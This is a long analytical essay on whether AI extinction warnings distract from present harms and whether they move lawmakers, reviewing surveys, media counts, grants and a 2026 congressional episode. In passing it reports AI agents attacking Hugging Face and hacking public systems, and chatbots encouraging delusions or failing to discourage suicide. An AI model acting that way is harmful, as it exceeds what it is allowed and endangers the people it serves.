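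The best argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms holds even if everyone involved is sincere. In the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Extinction has an advantage in attracting that attention because anyone who accepts even a small chance of it has a reason to rank it above every other harm. Famous scientists and company heads can also reach ministers far more easily than someone denied a flat by a faulty algorithm. Ministers might then hold a summit, announce a rule for future systems and believe they have dealt with AI.

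This question combines three separate claims. Individuals might worry less about present harms after reading about extinction. Newsrooms and funders might shift space and money from present harms to extinction. Legislators and regulators might pass or enforce fewer rules on present harms. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might keep worrying about deepfakes while the committee that could act on them spends its hearings on superintelligence.

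### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence on individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

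Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines each group read would differ in subject but not in how dramatic they were.

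Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should give present harms lower ratings. The changes in those ratings were as follows:

| Rating of present harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
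|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number of tests because with so many, a few results will look impressive by chance. After the correction, only the +0.18 is statistically significant, and the distraction claim predicts a decrease. The participants had evidently taken in what they read, because the same headlines raised their rating of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

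A defender of the distraction claim could point to the second experiment's −0.42, a modest fall on a ten-point scale that only just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment was larger and found a small rise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for that rise of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the earlier one unlikely. But the two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and each person rated one present harm, whereas people in the third rated all of them. Extinction headlines may therefore make present harms seem less important to some audiences, or when the question is asked in certain ways. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems about right.

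The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* leads with the study's most widely reported finding, that people worry more about present harms than about future catastrophe. Only the comparison between groups tests whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because a person can worry more about losing her job than about extinction and still worry less about her job than she did last week.

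The experiments have other limits. Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than years of news, podcasts and bestselling books. The participants came from Prolific, a website for people who choose to take surveys, and balancing them for gender and ideology does not make them typical. Most importantly, participants can rate both extinction and fraud a nine, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose how much to give each. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the outcomes, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

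Even with these limits, the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction generally distract people from other worries. When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the paper hadn't persuaded him.

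Others have replied that the experiments measured the wrong thing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results don't settle whether talk of extinction affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. This is a fair reply, because Myers West's complaint was about enforcement and Hanna and Bender's was about regulators, and neither depends on what survey participants think after reading five headlines.

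### News coverage and grants

News coverage of AI became more alarmed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares the language of articles from before and after the release. The share of language about warnings grew to as much as three times its earlier level, and the share about risky situations to as much as 1.87 times. Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" also became more common. This vagueness may be a problem both for people worried about extinction and for people worried about present harms, because a reader who has learned only that AI is dangerous doesn't know whether to ask for a limit on computing power or a privacy law.

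Extinction did not come to dominate news coverage of AI as alarm grew. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify 47,731 descriptions of negative effects in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental risks. In North America, societal risks had a share of 50.9% and existential risks 6.7%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reached a compatible result using a different classification and articles from six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common subject overall, although right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious users.

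These counts are strong evidence that journalists were still covering present harms, at least up to late 2024. They don't measure prominence, since an interview on the evening news and a paragraph on page 14 each count as one article. They also omit most paywalled stories and can't show what journalists would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Whether a warning about extinction seems to distract from present harms also depends on how attention is measured. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in one month, 60 of them on present harms, and 150 in the month after a dramatic warning, 70 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 60% to 47%, but the number has risen by ten. Someone who cares about relative priority will say that the warning distracted the newspaper, while someone who cares about how much readers learn will say that it helped.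 Both could be wrong about the cause, because the newspaper might have run 80 stories on present harms without the warning.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs of distraction in the months after the pause letter. Google searches for algorithmic bias, and for most of the people and organisations that work on present harms, stayed level or rose. Several of the best-known critics of AI companies, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

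A statistical model of the search data that controlled for general interest in AI gave mixed results. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by about 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These figures can be read as causal only if nothing outside the model influenced both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year with a major AI story nearly every week.

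Some funding for work on present harms grew after the extinction warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after the warnings became prominent, it gave $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. It also renewed its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, at a higher annual rate. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

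These grants show that funding for work on present harms did not stop at once, but they are weak evidence against a slower or smaller effect. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so a decline might appear only later. ChatGPT also made it easier to raise money for anything connected with AI, so organisations working on present harms might have received even more without the extinction warnings.

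Evidence that existential-risk work is well funded doesn't settle the matter either, because the effect on present-harms work depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, or perhaps more, but gives no source. A donor who would otherwise have bought malaria nets takes nothing from the Algorithmic Justice League by paying for research on misaligned AI, but a technology foundation with a fixed AI budget might.

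*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a complaint that goes beyond money. It is that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students, placing sympathisers in influential jobs and getting governments to see AI their way. The paper notes that the other side disputes this imbalance. Nobody seems to have counted how many influential jobs these sympathisers hold.

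### What legislators and prosecutors did

The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 is probably the critics' best example. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle. Swoboda and colleagues find the summit's focus unsurprising, since climate summits also spend more time on global warming than on local air pollution. This division of labour is sensible, provided that someone does address present harms.

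A UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate issues such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues that a focus on immediate harms can also leave people out, because neither side of the debate pays enough attention to the global South. Its example is Kenya, where organised misinformation was a problem before large language models existed.

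US politicians kept acting on present harms while extinction was in the news. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights, although introducing a bill commits them to very little. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in 2024 on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This record is closer to the opposite of what one would expect if warnings of extinction were crowding out laws on present harms.

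The most recent evidence is about enforcement. On 14 October 2026, about a month after the warnings that Lennard, Ball and Marcus objected to, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups. Florida had filed a suit in June, before the warnings.

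The suits show that prominent talk of extinction doesn't stop officials from acting on present harms, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such talk slows officials down. Lawyers usually prepare such cases for months, so they had probably done most of the work before Coxon wrote anything. Attorneys general also enforce existing laws, and their staff don't compete for legislative time.

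Lennard's own examples weaken her case a little, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI had become a national movement after more than three years of well-publicised warnings about extinction. She could reply that the movement would have been larger or grown faster without those warnings.

Concern about existential risk and concern about present harms may also help each other. Narayanan distinguishes distraction in people's opinions from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thinks that neither has happened. He says that since the 2023 executive order the two camps have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. A dramatic warning may persuade a busy legislature to take up AI, which gives people who want rules on hiring software a bill to add them to. But an argument about extinction could also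 plausibly delay the bill until the session ends. Finding out which happens more often would require examining particular bills.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues have done the most to turn the distraction claim into an explicit argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write proposals for future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

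They note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and attribute the rise to ChatGPT. A popular product is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction, and more investment could pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. This seems right, although the warnings may also have made a smaller contribution.

They reply to the point about executives that rich companies influence policy in every industry, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. They add that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the best-known statement on extinction, in May 2023. The wealth of AI companies explains why their executives get meetings with ministers, but not what they choose to discuss.

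Swoboda and colleagues are least convincing on how companies frame the debate. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns with regulators. Pichai was responding to a scandal that customers had already noticed, and the agreements concerned what employees could say, so neither case shows which risks executives bring up when they are free to choose. In September 2026 the heads of three companies chose to bring up existential risk. This makes the critics' factual premise stronger than it was when Swoboda and colleagues wrote, but it doesn't show that anybody who heard the executives lost interest in fraud.

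On legislation, they cite Newsom and Biden, whose decisions do count against the idea that politicians deal only with future AI. They also deny that attention to one danger must come at the expense of others, because a person who starts to worry about one danger from a technology may begin to notice more. But they concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about discrimination may give priority to removing biased and abusive text from training data, which may be nearly useless to someone worried about AI takeover.

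The argument's first premise combines all four effects, so a critic has to defend every one, even though any one of them would be enough to cause distraction. The argument also leaves out what may be the most important route to distraction, the choice of experts. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) works through a case in which people define AI safety as preventing catastrophe from future systems. Research on present harms then automatically loses priority, and people who know how to prevent those harms aren't invited to political discussions about safety. This case is also imagined and doesn't establish that governments define safety so narrowly, but it describes a mechanism that opinion polls and counts of bills wouldn't detect.

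Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. That is a fair description of the evidence, but a claim can lack support because nobody has looked properly. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is worth knowing, though none of the reasoning depends on it.)

Even proof that talk of extinction distracts from present harms wouldn't show that anyone had done something wrong. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Moving some hearings from smaller harms to extinction is good prioritisation if the chance of extinction is a few per cent, and a waste if it is negligible. Bristow and colleagues observe that much of the quarrel over resources comes from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. But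 Price's rule is more useful for deciding when a government should start paying attention than when it should stop. A government can't use it to work out how many hearings a 5% risk deserves when other people are being wrongly arrested now, and Price himself recommends that the same community work on both extinction risk and present harms.

### What would settle it

The evidence contradicts the claim that talk of extinction draws individuals' attention away from present harms, at least for brief exposure to news. It also contradicts the crude claim that warnings of extinction stop institutions from acting on present harms. Nobody has properly tested whether newsrooms, funders and legislatures do less about present harms than they would have without the warnings, though most of the data needed to test this already exists.

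September 2026 offers a reasonable test of whether talk of extinction reduces news coverage of present harms. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts created a surge of interest, and Hubinger's alone had 37.2 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it. Researchers could count each outlet's stories on AI fraud, discrimination and unsafe advice in the weeks before and after the posts, and see whether such stories fell most at the outlets that gave the warnings the most space. They would need to report the number of these stories as well as their share of coverage, and check for other big AI stories that broke in the same weeks.

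Tracking the same funders over several years would help show whether work on existential risk has drawn money away from work on bias. If foundations cut their support for work on bias when they began to support work on existential risk, that would be evidence of distraction, but new money from donors who had never funded work on bias would not be. A better experiment on individuals would show people warnings about extinction repeatedly over some months and then make them choose between causes, for instance by dividing a real donation between a group that works on extinction and one that works on wrongful arrests.

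American state legislatures are the most promising place to test the claim about laws, because there are 50 of them and they take up different bills in different years. A researcher could compare states that debated a bill on catastrophic risk with states that did not, and see which passed more laws on deepfakes or automated hiring in the same session. California could skew the results because it legislates about technology more than most states do, which would make concern about catastrophic risk and concern about present harms seem to reinforce each other whether or not they do. Comparing each state with its own earlier sessions would partly correct for this.

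The claim about expertise may be the easiest to check. Legislatures commonly publish the names of committee witnesses, so a researcher could count how many witnesses at AI hearings since 2022 spoke about loss of control and how many spoke about people already harmed by algorithms, then check whether the second number fell as the first rose.

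## Do extinction warnings win support for new rules?

Warnings of extinction may not reduce people's concern about present harms, but they could still do nothing for policy if the people who hear them don't support any particular rule. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 60% of people already express concern about losing control of AI. But in the paper's own survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians have little reason to take on a rich industry over an issue voters rank that low. Campaigners therefore want to know which messages could get worried people to sign a petition or call a representative.

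### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages dealt with each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, in random combinations, and picked the ones they found most and least compelling as reasons to act. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times. This method stops people from giving every message top marks, as they tend to when rating messages one by one.

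Messages about existential risk scored lowest. Most demographic groups ranked them last or second to last, and even 18-to-24-year-olds ranked them only fourth. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and the three about children did well most consistently. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

A message that ranks low can still have an effect. Suppose that 5 people in 100 would contact their representative without any prompting, 8 would do so after a warning about extinction, and 12 would after a message about jobs. The extinction warning would rank below the jobs message but still raise the number of people who make contact by more than half. The test can't show whether the warning has such an effect or none, because every respondent saw messages and nobody had to contact anyone. Its questions were also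 about taking action in general, not about supporting a specific rule. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi had a control group, but they measured beliefs about AI's dangers, and someone can believe in a danger without wanting any particular law.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that makes someone doubt what is real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, respondents picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Agreement between demographic groups doesn't solve this problem for extinction, because every group saw the same three warnings.

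So the test is good evidence that a campaign that can use only one message shouldn't warn about extinction, but much weaker evidence for the paper's further suggestion that a popular movement about catastrophic risk could be counterproductive.

The researchers are not neutral. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion to find people who might take action on AI. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four write as members of the AI safety community and accept the argument for existential risk, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain its low score. But they have a strategy to promote. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, though they concede that it might lead only to age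 limits on chatbots. Researchers who aren't planning a campaign should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact ranking.

### Why extinction might be a poor slogan

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. First, people defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing them. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, but most people guess far less. A scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, may therefore feel unrealistic however strong the argument for it. Third, people respond best to information they can connect with their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

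The message test measured none of these, and the paper acknowledges that applying them to AI is an inference from other subjects. The first explanation fits the results rather poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The strongest public reaction the paper identifies was to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the British summit that November, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. Search data are volatile and don't show which rules people wanted, but they don't suggest that the public avoids thinking about death. The third explanation fits better, since any parent can imagine losing a child and most workers can imagine losing a job.

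Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about extinction from AI could rise from their low score once people have seen smaller failures of the same kind. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Testing the same 18 messages on a new sample would show whether that attack and the other incidents of 2026 have changed their ranking.

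The message about jobs was the most compelling of the 18, but it may not move people to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw the threat to their work as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

### Stories about the reader's own life

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *The As-If Machine*) ran into the same difficulty in two experiments that did have control groups. One was about American science funding (1,007 participants) and the other was about protecting satellites from cyberattack (894 participants). Neither was about AI rules, but they tested whether making a distant danger concrete changes what people want governments to do, as people who write AI scenarios often assume.

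The As-If Machine is a program that helps people write a story about themselves. It asks about their circumstances, drafts an opening in which an event disrupts their life, and suggests short continuations as they write. In the first experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about a day when an attack on satellites stopped services such as navigation and card payments. For comparison, one group read an expert's story on the same topic, and another used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of the policy.

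The differences between the people who wrote about the issue and the other groups, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against readers of the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, against writers on an unrelated topic | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, against readers of the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
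| Policy support, against writers on an unrelated topic | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 puts the average writer above about 70% of the readers, and a difference of 0.16 above about 56%. The personal stories made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but they substantially changed views about policy on only one of them.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the reason may be that people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views. In both experiments, the stories tended to have larger effects on people who knew less about the subject. The researchers didn't vary how settled people's views were, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right,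 stories may be less likely to change minds about AI now than in 2020. AI was probably more like satellite security then and is more like science funding now, with constant coverage and a president who has taken a side.

Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. In the science experiment, 13% of the substantive complaints described this problem. In the satellite experiment, 17% of complaints were that the story never explained how an attack had caused the disruption or how better policy could have prevented it. These are shares of complaints, not of all participants, so the problem was far from universal, but it matches what Trippenbach and colleagues heard in their focus groups. A story about an AI agent that locks a clinic out of its records would need to mention the safety test that nobody ran, or readers may conclude only that the clinic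 should have kept paper copies.

Some participants also found the vivid details hard to believe. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Complaints about plausibility were more frequent in the satellite experiment, where the stories changed views about policy more, so an implausible detail evidently doesn't ruin a story for everyone. All these results come from questions that people answered immediately after six or seven minutes of writing, and it isn't known whether the effects last.

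### September to December 2026

Experiments like these measure what ordinary people say after reading or writing a few hundred words. In September 2026, members of Congress reacted to a real warning, with an election two months away.

Congress already had bills to consider. On 23 July, a bipartisan group introduced a bill to strengthen oversight of the most advanced models (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A press release on Capitol Releases included a call for Congress to act "before the next major incident". The attack on Hugging Face happened the same month, but neither it nor the bill drew much attention in Congress as a whole.

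Jacob Coxon's extinction warning, posted on 8 September, won support for new rules. He had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity to publish it. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, backed the warning with the estimate of more than 10%, and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for prudent policymaking and said that "we need AI to flourish". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select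 committee. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, went on a daytime talk show and brought up legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

The warnings did not persuade the Trump administration. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns, and Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported that his priority was staying ahead of China. That weekend, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. On Monday 14 September, Trump posted that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president,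 according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was more polite but no more willing to legislate. He said on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could "self-regulate", and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported some dissent in his party. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he too wanted the industry to act first. Several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their party's policy lunch that day.

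A few senators kept trying to pass AI legislation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a narrow bill requiring an off switch that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms. Cruz was meanwhile negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled, and no committee would act before the election.

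Later that day, Trump announced that he and the leaders of several of the largest AI companies had signed a voluntary accord. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Some companies were already doing parts of this. The accord assigns duties to specific actors, but it doesn't give anybody the power to penalise a company that fails to comply. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

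In November the Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) described plans for legislation on AI systems and data centres. Revised House proposals followed on 19 November. The next day, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to get rules in place quickly. Early in December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) still described action as a task for the new Congress. Three months after Coxon's post, there were many promises and one voluntary accord, but no new federal law.

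### How much of this did the warnings cause?

The timing suggests that the warnings mattered. The Hugging Face attack had been public since July, but members of Congress demanded a special session only after Coxon's post. They did so within days, and many of them mentioned the post.

But their arguments relied largely on the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in support of their bill for a federal testing programme. In the letter, quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they said that swarms of rogue agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Solender observes that the two parties now cooperate mostly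 after crises, and the article's examples are laws that Congress passed after real events, a pandemic and a riot.

The comparison with 2023 supports the same conclusion. In May 2023, a distinguished group of people signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. It received enormous publicity, but Trippenbach and colleagues find little strong evidence that it increased public interest in regulation. In 2026, much the same claim from far less famous people prompted a rush of activity in Congress. Incidents are the obvious difference, but AI had also become far more capable, opposition to data centres had spread, and an election was approaching, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A reasonable guess is that the incidents gave legislators a reason to act and the warnings prompted them to do it then.

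Most of what legislators proposed after Coxon's warning predated it. The FRONTIER Act dated from July, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and a House bill requiring an off switch had also been proposed already. The main new idea was the promised ban on superintelligence. This suggests that an alarming warning helps most when somebody has already drafted rules, since legislators can't write a testing regime in a few days.

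Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger gave a probability. Neither needed a thought experiment about a machine with a strange goal. People seem to have listened because of where the two had worked and what Coxon had given up, so the episode is poor evidence that stories like the paperclip machine persuade politicians.

Extinction warnings may still have had an indirect effect. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people in the AI safety community, including themselves, "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and that this makes them unusual. A story that moves almost no one could still recruit a few hundred specialists, some of whom end up inside AI companies and speak with authority twenty years later. A survey of the general public would not detect this effect. Researchers would have to interview the specialists to learn how many were first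 drawn in by the paperclip thought experiment and how many by something else, such as a well-paid job.

Lack of time, the Senate's voting threshold and a dispute over state laws also stood in the way of new rules. When Solender's first article appeared, the House had four working days left before the election. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes. People who agreed about the danger disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, so a senator could believe everything Coxon wrote and still vote against the FRONTIER Act. The act would override state laws for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and strong federal standards but opposed overriding state laws with anything weaker.

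Trump and Johnson had their own reasons for refusing. Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight in 2025, long before these warnings, so the warnings can't have caused his opposition, though they may have made it easier to express. Johnson answered them by ruling out a moratorium, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't impose. A complete halt sounds like the natural remedy for a danger of human extinction, and an opponent can reject a halt without discussing audits or incident reports.

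Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed an accord at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The accord was some progress, and the meeting probably would not have happened without the September uproar, but the accord may also have reduced the pressure for a law. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

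The midterm results don't show whether extinction warnings persuaded voters. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails on AI. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act and so has a stake in that conclusion. Elections also decide many questions at once, and someone who voted against a nearby data centre has not necessarily endorsed safety tests for frontier models.

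### What a warning costs the person who gives it

The ranking Democrat on one committee (its most senior minority-party member) thought Coxon had damaged his own cause. The member told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility.

This is direct evidence that such warnings can put lawmakers off, but it comes from one member, in an article that counts dozens who reacted the other way. The member also agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. So the warning lowered the member's opinion of the person who gave it without making the member oppose action. A less patient sceptic might have stopped taking meetings on AI altogether, and would be less likely to appear in an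 article about lawmakers who want to act.

In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger were already concerned in their research agenda, ARCHES, about the association between existential risk from AI and science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control but also make serious debate look like a blockbuster. A warning from an engineer who resigned should suffer less from this association than a story about paperclips, because the story is fiction. The association can still do harm, since a legislator who connects AI with killer robots may not read a dull memo about audit standards.

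How much credibility a warning ought to cost depends on what the speaker predicts. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that Hubinger's 10% is right and that there is no risk at all. If ten years then pass safely, the probability that Hubinger was right should fall only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

or about 47%, because a 10% risk usually doesn't happen. If Hubinger had said 90%, the same ten years would bring it down to about 9%. People who give modest probabilities therefore have little to fear from a careful audience. Most audiences aren't that careful. Coxon wrote that builders believe AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, but many people will remember a prediction that it would. If 2030 ends uneventfully, they will probably count it as a false alarm, and the next person who asks for a safety rule may have to answer for it.

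Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction but tells Congress only about fraud and hacking is withholding what they consider the most important fact. A legislator is better off hearing the figure and asking what it is based on.

Credibility also depends on who is listening. Trump treated the executives' request for regulation as a sign of bad business sense, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. The request could equally make them more credible, since people seldom lie to lose money, though critics such as Marcus think the warnings have been good for business. Trump grouped people who want guardrails on AI with people who warn about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. A better argument may not help much once people associate a warning with a political party.

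Senators Hawley and Blumenthal based their letter on cases of AI agents breaking into other people's systems, and asked for a vote on a bill they had already written. This case was easier to make than one based on extinction risk, because a sceptical colleague can look up whether the break-ins happened but can't check a 10% chance of extinction.

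## What has the argument contributed to laws and bills?

In October 2016, a White House report on the future of AI considered the fear that superintelligent machines would escape human control. It concluded that this fear should have very little effect on policy, because the government should do nearly the same things in the near future whether or not the fear was justified. The report recommended that the government work on the safety, security and privacy problems it could already see, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

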